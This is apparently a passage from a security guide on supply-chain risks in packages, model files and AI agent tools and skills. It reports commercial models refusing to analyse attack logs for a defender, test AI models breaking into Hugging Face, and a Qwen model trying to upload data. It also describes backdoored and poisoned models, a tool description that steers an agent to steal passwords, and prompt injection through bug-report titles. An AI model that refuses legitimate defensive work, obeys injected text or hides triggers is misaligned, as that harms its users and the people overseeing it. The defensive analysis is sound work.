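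| Safeguard | Who applies it | LiteLLM, March 2026 | XZ Utils, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning with hashes | Installing firm | Stops it | Delays it until the next update |
| Seven-day waiting period | Installing firm | Stops it | Fails |
| Blocking install scripts | Installing firm | Fails | Fails |
| Isolated builds | Both sides | Stops the theft at LiteLLM; limits a customer's loss | Fails |
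| Trusted publishing | Maintainer | Stops the direct upload | Fails |
| Checking provenance | Installing firm, if the maintainer publishes it | Could have exposed the upload, but LiteLLM had none | Makes the code harder to hide |

Pinning means fixing a dependency to one exact version, ideally with a cryptographic hash of its contents. The hash matters because the code behind a tag or version name can change. Projects that had pinned Trivy's component to a tag got the malicious code, while those that had pinned it to a commit hash, which identifies the code itself, did not. Packages have a similar weakness because maintainers can add files to an existing release, although PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days (Willison, 2026). Some tools that seem to pin don't record hashes, and PyPI singles out pip freeze, a common command that records only names and versions.

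A lockfile protects the firm that keeps it, but not people who install a library the firm publishes. They get whatever dependency versions the library's metadata allows. Updating a lockfile can also let malware in. A developer who regenerated one on the morning of 24 March could have recorded the malicious version and its hash.

A firm can guard against malicious updates with a waiting period, by setting its installer to ignore any release that has been public for less than, say, seven days. Python's two main installers, pip and uv, both support this. PyPI quarantined the LiteLLM releases within three hours and the Telnyx releases within four, so a one-day wait would have been enough to avoid either. LiteLLM would also have avoided the poisoned Trivy scanner if its pipeline had waited before accepting new versions.

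Willison calls waiting to install new releases the best defence currently available, but acknowledges that it relies on someone else spotting the attack. If every firm waited seven days, attacks that only victims notice would surface seven days later. The LiteLLM case lends this concern some support, since users sent PyPI 13 reports after crashes on their machines alerted them. But security companies also scan new releases without installing them on anything valuable, and reports from such trusted researchers automatically triggered the quarantine of Telnyx. Waiting works as long as enough people check new releases in the meantime, so large firms that wait should help to pay for those checks.

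A waiting period doesn't help against a careful attacker. A seven-day wait would have let in the XZ Utils back door four weeks before it was discovered. Most companies escaped because stable Linux distributions take months to adopt new library versions.

Blocking install scripts stops only some malicious packages. Many npm packages run a small program during installation, and attackers have often put their code there, so developers can tell npm to skip these scripts. LiteLLM's malware used a start-up file in one version and ordinary package code in the other, neither of which is an install script. Attackers on npm have also adapted by avoiding the install step. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) links to a case of nearly 800 malicious packages with instructions for developers to load them in their code. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config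 and script security now generally available* (2026) warns that a dependency fetched straight from a code repository could run commands during installation even with scripts off, and announces a setting to refuse such dependencies. Turning scripts off is still worthwhile because it is easy and stops simple attacks.

Isolating builds limits what malicious code can reach when it runs. Dholakia and Jaff announced that LiteLLM would split its pipeline into separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. If it had done so earlier, the poisoned scanner would have found no publishing credentials. A customer can do something similar by first installing each new version on a test machine that holds no credentials and can't reach the internet. Version 1.82.8 would have crashed that machine with its runaway processes but stolen nothing. However, this test won't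 catch code that stays harmless until it detects a live system.

Trusted publishing replaces the permanent token with a short-lived credential. A maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish a package. When that workflow runs, the build service confirms its identity and the registry issues the credential. GitHub (2025) explains that npm then accepts releases only from the authorised workflow. FutureSearch concludes that trusted publishing would have prevented the LiteLLM attack. It would have prevented a direct upload with a stolen token, but if the scanner and the publishing step had still shared a single job, malicious code in the scanner could have requested the short-lived credential itself. The publishing step therefore also needs to be isolated from the scanner. Even these measures don't stop every attack. In October 2026, LiteLLM's improved pipeline built,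 signed and published a malicious release.

### What a signature proves

A signature proves that whoever controlled a key signed this exact file, so any later change can be detected. Provenance is a signed record of where and how a package was built that lets users trace it to a repository and a workflow. Both help against someone who tampers with a finished package or uploads one from outside. They don't show that the code is harmless or that anyone with authority ordered the build.

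Proulx (2026) analysed malicious versions of Red Hat's npm packages that passed every such check. The attackers had run the build from a temporary branch, a side copy of the project's code, and never touched the main branch, which Red Hat had protected. npm accepted the packages because the repository and workflow filename matched the expected ones, and it did not check the branch. The provenance was genuine and named the temporary branch, but nobody had looked at the branch name.

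Maintainers can close that gap with an optional setting, though many leave it blank. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* recommends naming a release environment in npm's configuration, then using GitHub to restrict which branches may use it.

In October 2026 a flaw in npm's trusted publishing became public. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom Security had found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with over 10 million downloads between them. npm identified the trusted repository by its name rather than its permanent ID. If a project's owner gives up a GitHub account name, someone else can register it, and BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* explains that the new owner could then obtain identity tokens that look just like the old owner's, so an attacker would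 not have to steal anything. GitHub, which runs npm, released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report.

A firm that checks provenance should compare each release's record with those of earlier releases to see whether the repository, branch and workflow are the usual ones. A missing record can also be informative. GitHub says that when a package suddenly stops using trusted publishing, people in the open-source community take it as a sign that an attacker may have uploaded the release with stolen credentials.

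### When to wait and when to patch

A month after the malicious releases, LiteLLM's users faced the opposite risk, that of not updating. An SQL injection flaw, CVE-2026-42208, affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. When a program sent its key, the gateway inserted the key's text into a database query. An outsider could send database commands in place of a key, and the gateway would run them before deciding whether to let the sender in. This gave access to the stored keys for every model provider.

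*CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026) reports the timing observed by the security company Sysdig. GitHub's public advisory database listed the flaw on 24 April at 16:17 UTC, and the first attack came 36 hours and 7 minutes later, on 26 April at 04:24. (Some press reports say 26 hours, which doesn't fit the timestamps.) The attacker went directly to the three database tables that hold the most valuable secrets. Sysdig saw attempts but no use of stolen keys, so the incident is evidence of how fast attackers move but not of a successful theft.

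The fixed version, 1.83.7, came out on 19 April, according to The Hacker News (2026). A firm that strictly waited seven days before installing new releases would have installed it on 26 April at the earliest, the day of the attack. After the March compromise, LiteLLM had suggested pinning to "v1.82.6 or earlier". Those versions were free of malware, but 1.82.6 contained the SQL injection flaw, so firms that had followed this advice were exposed too.

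A firm can decide whether an update should skip the waiting period by comparing two probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that the new release is malicious and someone discovers this before the period ends. Let *q* be the chance that attackers use a known flaw in the current version against the firm during the same period. If either event would do the firm about the same harm, which is plausible for a gateway because both expose all its keys, the firm should install the update at once when *q* > *p* and wait when *p* > *q*.

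A routine update fixes no known security flaw, so *q* is close to zero and waiting is the better choice even if malicious releases are very rare. The firm should install the fix for the SQL injection flaw, even if as many as one LiteLLM release in 100 were malicious, which is a pessimistic guess. A gateway that anyone on the internet can reach, with a published flaw that can be exploited without a password, surely has more than a 1% chance of being attacked within a week.

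Not every security fix is urgent for every user. In April, LiteLLM (2026) described a login bypass that affected only installations with one optional login method switched on. For everyone else, *q* was zero despite the bug's critical rating, so they could wait to update.

This leads to a rule that a small firm could apply:

1. Install routine updates from a lockfile with hashes, and only once they have been public for seven days.
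2. Skip the wait when a published advisory names the version in use and an attacker could reach the flaw in the firm's own setup. For components with wide reach, such as a gateway, install the fix within 24 hours, weekends included.
3. Install the version that the advisory names as fixed, not simply the newest one, and run it first on an isolated machine.
4. If the firm can't meet the deadline, take the component off the internet until it can.

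In March the rule would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM versions, since no advisory called for updating to them. A firm that relied on GitHub's database would have installed the fix by 16:17 on Saturday 25 April, twelve hours before the first attack, but one that patches only on working days would have installed it too late.

Automated tools can do part of this. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates, skip waiting periods for security fixes by default, according to PyPI. A firm should also watch the project's own announcements for its few highest-ranked dependencies. Clark records that LiteLLM's maintainers published their advisory on 20 April, nearly four days before it appeared in the database.

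An attacker who controls a project could exploit this exception by announcing an "urgent security fix" that is really malware. When an advisory appears only on the project's own page, somebody should compare the old and new packages before installing the update. The fix for CVE-2026-42208 was a small change to how the gateway builds one query, although a release usually includes other changes. The comparison has to use the files on the registry, because the malicious code in March was in LiteLLM's published packages but never in its public repository.

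### Who does the extra work

Open-source developers can fairly complain that when a bank asks the maintainers of each of its 2,000 packages for signed releases and a completed security questionnaire, it is asking strangers, many of them volunteers, to do unpaid work. AI has added to their workload. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that maintainers have to sort through more reports in the same limited time, and Techzine describes them as inundated with mostly useless AI-generated fixes. ReversingLabs reports that eight organisations, including the Python Software Foundation and the Rust Foundation, have warned that the situation is near breaking point and asked major users for firm commitments of support. Overload is also a security problem, since it was a tired maintainer who gave Jia Tan access to XZ Utils.

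The complaint fits the March attack less well, because Trivy and LiteLLM both belong to companies with paying customers, and pinning a scanner is not a great burden for a company. The complaint applies mainly to small transitive dependencies, which volunteers often maintain and users may not know by name.

The installing firm can do much of the work itself, including lockfiles, waiting periods and isolated tests. For work that only a maintainer can do, such as reviewing bug reports and setting up trusted publishing, a firm that depends on the package can send money or a tested patch instead of a questionnaire. Money probably does the most good when it funds shared infrastructure. For example, the Alpha-Omega funding programme supports the jobs of two security specialists whose work benefits every Python user. They wrote PyPI's account of the attacks and worked with LiteLLM's and Telnyx's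 maintainers while the attacks were under way.

Outside audits help when the auditors also help fix what they find. In Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with the security company Trail of Bits, AI models search for flaws, and engineers check the results and write fixes with the maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counts 64 proposed code changes and 51 reported issues across 19 projects in the first week. LiteLLM joined later, after a separate audit by Veria Labs had found the critical login bypass. But such audits mainly make code safer, and the March attackers didn't need a flaw in LiteLLM's code to publish under its name.

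Audits also produce fixes, and attackers can use a public fix to locate the flaw it repairs. LiteLLM now distributes fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry first, so that some organisations can install them before the fixes and advisories become public. This protects the organisations with early access but leaves other users unknowingly vulnerable for longer. Details of the flaw may also leak, because anyone with access to the private registry can compare the old and new versions. The arrangement is defensible if the private period lasts days rather than months, but it gives other users a reason to install the fix on the day it becomes public.

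## Checking a downloaded model before loading it

A downloaded model's file can run an attacker's code on the machine that loads it. Even if the file is clean, the weights can produce bad output, perhaps only when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. A firm can avoid most of the risk of malicious code by choosing the right file format. Hidden behaviour in the weights has no comparable fix, so the firm has to rely on knowing where the weights came from and limiting what the model can access.

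### How a model file runs code

When Python loads a pickle file, it carries out the instructions stored there in order. Most are harmless, such as making a list or adding a number to it, but attackers can misuse two that libraries need for rebuilding complicated objects. GLOBAL looks up a function by name in any installed Python module, and REDUCE calls that function with values from the file. An attacker can use GLOBAL to fetch the function that runs operating-system commands, and REDUCE to call it with a command that copies the machine's passwords. The command runs before the model has finished loading, and the model may work normally afterwards.

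Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, has no such instructions. The file contains a header that lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. GGUF, a popular format for running language models on ordinary computers, also holds only data. A malformed file could still exploit a bug in the program that reads it, as malformed images sometimes do, but the attacker would first have to find a bug, whereas running code is a documented feature of pickle.

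Safetensors doesn't protect a user who also runs code from the same repository. Standard libraries don't support every model design, so some publishers put Python files next to the weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs these files only if the user sets trust_remote_code, and many model pages include instructions to set it. The code then has the same access as a malicious pickle file. A repository's settings can also point to code in a second repository, in which case pinning the version of the weights doesn't pin the code.

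Datasets can carry loading code too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July break-in at the company that began with a malicious dataset and this kind of loading code. The intruders were AI models that OpenAI was testing, and Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with any public models.

Some models are available only as pickle files. PyTorch, the main library for building models, now opens these with a restricted loader by default. The loader permits only functions on an approved list, and some harmless models need others. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% had at least one model the restricted loader would refuse. Some libraries switch the protection off so that their users' models keep working. The paper also presents a loader that works out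 from a library's source code which functions its models need. In tests, this loader blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. A firm that needs a particular pickle model can convert it to safetensors once, on an isolated machine, and delete the original.

### How many unsafe and malicious files there are

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 repositories with a similar number of downloads. The fall is smaller than it looks, because the later study covered only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the earlier one included popular repositories of any age. New publishers have probably moved to safer formats while older models remain in use. The newer group still contained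 9,544 pickle files, some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Malicious files are much harder to count. Researchers disclosed about a hundred in February 2024. The largest figure since then came from Protect AI, a security company that scanned the site for Hugging Face. In April 2025 it reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. These are warnings, and few of them may be attacks. Hugging Face's own scan labelled 21 of the files in Qin and colleagues' study "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues read the instructions in those files by hand and found all 21 harmless. They also read 685 files with no scan result and found nothing malicious.

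Attacks therefore seem rare among popular new models. But a malicious upload may never reach 1,000 downloads a month, so studies of popular repositories are likely to miss it. A developer is more likely to come across one through a lookalike name or a link in a tutorial.

### What scanners catch and miss

A model scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them, and usually compares the functions they name with lists of safe and dangerous ones. This causes many false alarms, because harmless models and attacks can use the same function. Most of the 21 "unsafe" files were image-recognition models that used getattr, an ordinary Python function for fetching part of an object.

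In *Beyond F1*, a study from eBay, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested three scanners on 170 files they had built. They scored copies of the same file as one group, which gave 70 malicious and 65 harmless groups. The table compares their results with those of Qin and colleagues, who used mostly real models. False-alarm rates count only the harmless files on which the scanner reached a verdict.

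| Scanner | False alarms, Qin and colleagues | Verdict reached, Lan and colleagues | False alarms, Lan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 4.2% | 49.6% | 0% |
| PickleScan (used by Hugging Face) | 25.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Fickling | 99.6% | 81.5% | 100% |
| ModelAudit | not tested | 100% | 92.3% |

Every verdict ModelScan gave in the eBay test was correct, but it gave none for 48 of the 70 malicious groups. A pipeline that lets a file through whenever the scanner raises no alarm would have admitted all 48. ModelAudit caught every malicious group but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones, and staff who see that many false alarms will soon ignore them. Running the other two scanners alongside ModelAudit caught nothing more and removed none of its false alarms.

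Attackers can also design files to get past scanners. Qin and colleagues tested ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling on seven files packed in ways that AI libraries can open but scanners may not, and all three failed to scan any of them. They also built two files that first alter a table of abbreviations in Python, so that a harmless-looking code number later stands for the function that runs system commands. ModelScan scanned both and reported nothing. Real attackers have used a simpler trick, which is to break the pickle file deliberately. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two such models on Hugging Face. The site's scanner stopped with an error, but Python ran the malicious instructions before it reached the break.

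DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues propose, records what a file does with each suspicious function and uses a language model to judge that record. It caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark and flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. The researchers assembled the benchmark themselves, and an attacker who knows about the language model could put text in the file to mislead it. Even so, checking how a file uses a function is clearly better than checking only the function's name. A firm that can insist on safetensors mostly avoids the problem.

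### Who published the weights

Programs usually download a model by its account name and model name, neither of which is permanent. In *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that after a publisher deletes a Hugging Face account, someone else can register the name and upload a different model under the old address. Programs that still request that address then download the new model. The researchers did this with abandoned names that Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues still listed, and their code ran on both companies' cloud services. npm's trusted publishing had the same weakness with reused GitHub names.

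If a model's repository name on Hugging Face passes to a new owner, a firm could download the wrong model. It can protect itself by requesting an exact revision, which Hugging Face identifies by a hash. The new owner's repository won't contain that revision, so the download will fail.

Modified copies are harder to check. Large models often don't fit on a firm's hardware, so volunteers publish compressed versions that store each number with less precision. Compression changes nearly every weight, so the file's hash doesn't match anything the original developer published. The mismatch can't show whether the person who compressed the model also retrained it first. Models merged from several others are harder still. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that existing systems for recording where software came from can't represent a model with several parents from different organisations. It is safer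 to download the developer's original and compress it in-house.

Small files from third parties can change a model as much as new weights can. An adapter is a set of adjustments, often a small fraction of the model's size, that a program applies to the weights. A tokeniser converts text into the numbers the model processes, and its files often include a template that wraps every conversation. Someone who edits the template can add a hidden instruction to each prompt without changing the weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists malicious adapters and altered tokenisers alongside tampered weights, and recommends repeating safety tests after adapting a model.

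Model signing deals with part of this. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool that computes a hash of every file in a model, including the tokeniser, and signs the list. Users can then detect whether anyone has swapped a file on the hub or a mirror. As with packages, the signature shows who published the files, not whether they are harmless. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data will still sign the resulting model. Users who download a compressed copy also can't check it against the original developer's signature, because the files are different.

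### Why a hidden trigger survives testing

In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which drops the "h" from the name of the real developer, EleutherAI. The edited model's accuracy on a standard benchmark differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points, and only a test that included a question about the moon landing would have revealed the change.

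A backdoor is harder to find because the bad behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a trigger that the attacker chose. Suppose the trigger is an odd phrase that occurs by chance in one prompt in a billion. A firm that runs 100,000 test prompts will meet it with probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^100,000 ≈ 0.0001,

or one chance in 10,000. Ten times as many prompts raise that to only one in 1,000. Unlike ordinary program code, the weights offer no line that a reviewer could find suspicious.

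The trigger can also be an ordinary event that has not happened yet, such as a change of year. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Someone who tested such a model in 2023, using the current date, would have found nothing wrong. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against prompts that provoked bad behaviour taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely.

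Planting a backdoor takes little data. Souly, Rando and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and added documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. At every size, 250 such documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish when prompted with the trigger phrase, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. An honest developer therefore can't count on a huge training set to dilute poisoned documents. Gibberish is easy to teach, however, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model write subtly insecure code.

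The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters, to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to push the success rate above 80%, even though the datasets varied in size by a factor of about 100. This matters to a firm that fine-tunes on examples collected from customers or the web, since an outsider might be able to add a few dozen poisoned ones. An attacker who fine-tunes a popular model and republishes it can use many more, because they control all of the training data.

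### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Users of a model also depend on its country of origin, because governments there and at home can change the terms of its use. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Their chairmen compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. They expect models to be harder to remove because companies adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. They also warn that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that the models may behave differently in ways ordinary tests don't detect.

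*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports 12 recommendations, including an AI bill of materials and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

Users choose the models because, as the committees themselves say, they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones, and no American open-weight model competes at the same price. Companies can also run them without sending data to China. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US-based infrastructure, where one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. After Hugging Face was broken into in July, commercial models refused to analyse the attack logs because their safety filters couldn't tell a defender from an attacker.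 The company instead ran GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on its own machines, and none of the stolen credentials mentioned in the logs left its systems.

Several of the chairmen's arguments concern American policy more than the safety of a company that downloads a model. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of copying American models' abilities by collecting their answers in bulk. Such copying may justify action by Congress, but it is not evidence that the resulting models harm their users. The comparison with Huawei is only partly right, since a company with its own copy of the weights can keep running them if the developer stops publishing new ones. An American ban on the models would be more disruptive, because replacing a model can take months.

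The argument about behaviour deserves more attention from users. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes a test by the company Hirundo of Qwen3-Coder, an Alibaba model with 30 billion parameters. When the prompt said an application was for a US defence contractor, the code was 19% more likely to be hackable than when it was for a Chinese one. When the customer was a pro-democracy organisation in Hong Kong, the chance that the application exposed each user's secrets to all the others was 28% higher. Hirundo has an interest in the result because it promotes an altered version of the model that it says closes these gaps. The test also doesn't show that anyone planted the difference, which the model could have picked up from its training text. But the customer gets weaker code either way, and a benchmark won't reveal this if its prompts don't name the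 customer.

A firm can reasonably use a Chinese model to sort support tickets on a machine that holds no credentials. It should not use one to write software for a defence customer unless someone independently reviews all the code. A firm that sells to the US government should already have tested a replacement.

### A check in seven steps

The order matters, because the early steps are cheap and can make later ones unnecessary.

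1. **Source.** Follow the link from the developer's own website rather than searching the hub. Prefer the developer's account to a volunteer's copy, and write down where every adapter and tokeniser came from.
2. **Exact revision.** Download by revision hash, record a hash of each file and verify the signature if there is one. Keep the approved files in the firm's own storage and load only from there, so that later changes at the hub have no effect.
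3. **Format.** Accept safetensors or GGUF, and leave trust_remote_code off. If the model needs its own code, review that code like any other package and fix its revision too.
4. **Scan.** Scan any pickle file that remains. Count an unfinished scan as a failure, and have someone read each warning before deciding.
5. **Isolated loading.** Load the model for the first time on a machine with no credentials and no internet connection. Reject it if loading starts another program or tries to contact an outside address.
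6. **Behaviour tests.** Run the firm's real tasks, varying the names, dates, countries and types of customer in the prompts. Repeat the tests after any change to the weights, adapter or tokeniser. A pass shows that the model can do the job, but can't rule out a trigger.
7. **Restricted network.** In daily use, let the model's machine answer requests from the firm's application and block every connection it tries to open itself. Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) examines a case in which a Qwen model tried to upload data to a server in Beijing, and the security company replayed the moment 64 times to find out why. A blocked connection would have stopped the upload whatever the reason.

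The firm with the sales assistant could apply the last step to its delivery-prediction model, which holds a database password. A separate program can read the database instead and pass the model only that night's orders. This lowers the model's reach from 4 to 2 and its exposure from 6 to 4, so its total score falls from 24 to 8. A backdoor in the model could still produce wrong delivery dates, but it could no longer expose the database.

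## Controlling the tools and packages that AI agents install

The checks described so far rely on a person choosing each package or model, but an agent can choose and install components itself, often in the middle of a task. Adebayo reports that Bloom Security measured agents installing about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and up to 350 on a developer's, not counting transitive dependencies. As a security company, Bloom has an interest in alarming figures, but even half as many installations would be more than most firms review by hand.

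When an agent installs a package, it may also add the package's description to the model's prompt, which an ordinary installer does not do. The model can then treat text in that description as an instruction from the user. Agents usually run under the user's account, so they can carry out that instruction with access to the user's files, passwords and logged-in services.

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested how coding agents handle the installation steps in a project's documentation. The agents installed packages from untrusted registries almost every time. The same models found the attack when the researchers asked them to look for one, but they didn't check for attacks unprompted.

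### Tool servers, skills and extensions

A tool server, which usually follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), offers an agent actions such as sending an email or querying a database. The agent's software requests a list of the server's tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs, and puts that list in the model's prompt. To use a tool, the model returns the tool's name and inputs, and the server carries out the action with whatever credentials the user has given it. Some tool servers are ordinary npm or PyPI packages that run on the user's computer, and others run on their operator's machines.

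An agent skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. The scripts run on the user's computer with the user's permissions. Skills first appeared in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that two index sites listed 98,380 skills by January 2026.

Many AI coding assistants are editor extensions, which add functions to the program where developers write code. They can usually read the project's files and run commands with the developer's permissions, and many editors update them automatically.

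Developers also copy files of standing instructions for their agents from one project to another, and no lockfile records where these copies came from. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 such files and found that 10.1% were exact duplicates of files in unrelated projects. In about three quarters of the matching pairs, the two files belonged to different organisations.

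### A mail tool that changed in an update

Companies use the Postmark service to send email from their programs. In September 2025 an outsider copied the code of Postmark's tool server from a public GitHub repository and uploaded it to npm as postmark-mcp. Postmark had not published the server on npm, so developers who looked for it there found only the copy.

According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the first 15 versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the publisher controlled. The agent had no sign of trouble, because each email still reached its recipient and the tool returned its usual success message.

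Koi describes a tool that had become part of developers' daily work. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the package to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, and counts 1,643 downloads in total. Koi estimates that about 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but this rests on guesses about how many downloads led to regular use, and neither source gives a confirmed number of victims. The publisher deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but copies already on users' machines kept leaking mail.

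Lookalike tool servers still appear. In June 2026, a package called mcp-server-postgres imitated the official Postgres tool server and sent details of the computer to an outsider during installation, according to OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-postgres (npm)* (2026).

### Instructions hidden in a tool's description

A tool can do harm without containing malicious code. Suppose an agent has one tool for reading files and another, from a stranger, for converting currencies. The converter's description includes an instruction to read the user's password file first and pass its contents along as a "reference". If the model follows this instruction, it uses the trusted file tool to read the passwords and sends them to the stranger's server with the next conversion, while the user sees only an exchange rate.

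*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* traces every attack on agents' tool use that it reviewed to one cause, "principal trust inversion", in which the agent gives text from an outside source the authority of its user. Reviewing a tool before installation offers limited protection because the agent's software fetches the tool's description again when it reconnects, and the tool's operator may have changed it.

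*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan et al., 2025) scanned 1,899 open-source tool servers and found ordinary security flaws in 7.2% and signs of poisoned descriptions in 5.5%. These are scanner findings, so they don't show that this many publishers meant harm.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is its marketplace for skills. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Koi audited 2,857 ClawHub skills early in 2026 and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a single campaign. These posed as useful tools, such as a cryptocurrency tracker or a video summariser, and listed a fake prerequisite. Anyone who followed that step installed Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords and other data from Macs.

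*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) gives a later count of 1,184 malicious skills from twelve accounts, one of which published 677. The attackers inflated download counts and ratings so their skills ranked above genuine ones. Publishing required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old.

ClawHub responded by adding two automated scanners. Unit 42 still found five harmful skills available between February and May. One followed a malicious command with 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog exposed this skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. Two more used the same fake-prerequisite trick as the original campaign, and ClawHub's automated audit had passed one of them.

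The other two were schemes to make money from the agent's decisions. One made the agent recommend financial products through links that earned the publisher a commission. It fetched the links from the publisher's server each time, so the publisher could change the recommendations without updating the skill. The second directed agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. The harm to users is unknown because none of these investigations included a count of victims.

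### How many skills are malicious

Estimates vary enormously, mainly because some studies count possible flaws and others count confirmed attacks.

| Study | Skills examined | Flagged as risky | Malicious or still suspicious after closer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | 26.1% | Not counted |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 13.4% with a critical issue | 76 (1.9%) |
| Koi, ClawHub only | 2,857 | Not given | 341 (11.9%) |
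| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | 4.4% | 157 (0.16%) |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 238,180 | 3.8% to 41.9%, depending on scanner and marketplace | 15 of 2,887 flagged cases (0.52%) |

The first row comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which left out 7,353 skills that had disappeared from their repositories. Some of these were probably malicious. The second row comes from Snyk's *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which counts dangerous mistakes as well as malware as critical issues.

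Liu, Chen and colleagues used the most careful method. They searched all 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and ran the 4,287 flagged skills on isolated machines containing fake credentials. Two researchers then reviewed by hand the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious. More than 96% of the flagged skills were therefore not confirmed as malicious. The true number of malicious skills is probably higher than 157, because the researchers ran only flagged skills, and for at most 60 seconds, which could miss a delayed attack.

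*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five agreed on only 33. The researchers then took a sample of skills that two scanners had flagged and used a language model to check whether each skill fitted the rest of its project. Only 0.52% still looked suspicious. That figure applies only to the flagged sample, so it is not the share of all skills that are malicious. It also excludes ClawHub, and an attacker could get a malicious skill past the check by writing a convincing project around it.

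A few accounts with many listings can also change a marketplace's rate. One attacker was behind 54% of the skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious. In *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, the median publisher had one listing and the largest had 266. Someone choosing a skill therefore learns more from who published it than from the marketplace average.

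Someone else can take over a skill even when its original publisher is known. Some marketplaces link to skills on GitHub rather than hosting them, and Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills in seven abandoned repositories whose names an outsider could have registered. npm and Hugging Face had the same problem with reused names.

### Two compromised coding assistants

In July 2025 an attacker added data-wiping instructions to Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant whose extension had nearly one million installs, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a token in the build pipeline had more access than it needed. The attacker used it to put the malicious code into the public repository, and the pipeline automatically included it in version 1.84.0. The commit dates from 13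 July and the bulletin from 23 July, so the release was probably available for ten days at most. A syntax error stopped the code from running, and AWS found no changes to customers' systems.

The attack on Cline, another coding assistant, began with an AI agent that sorted bug reports. Cline had given this agent permission to run commands, and anyone on GitHub could file a report. An attacker could hide instructions in a report's title, make the agent run them, and plant files in a cache that was also used by the nightly release process, which held the publishing credentials.

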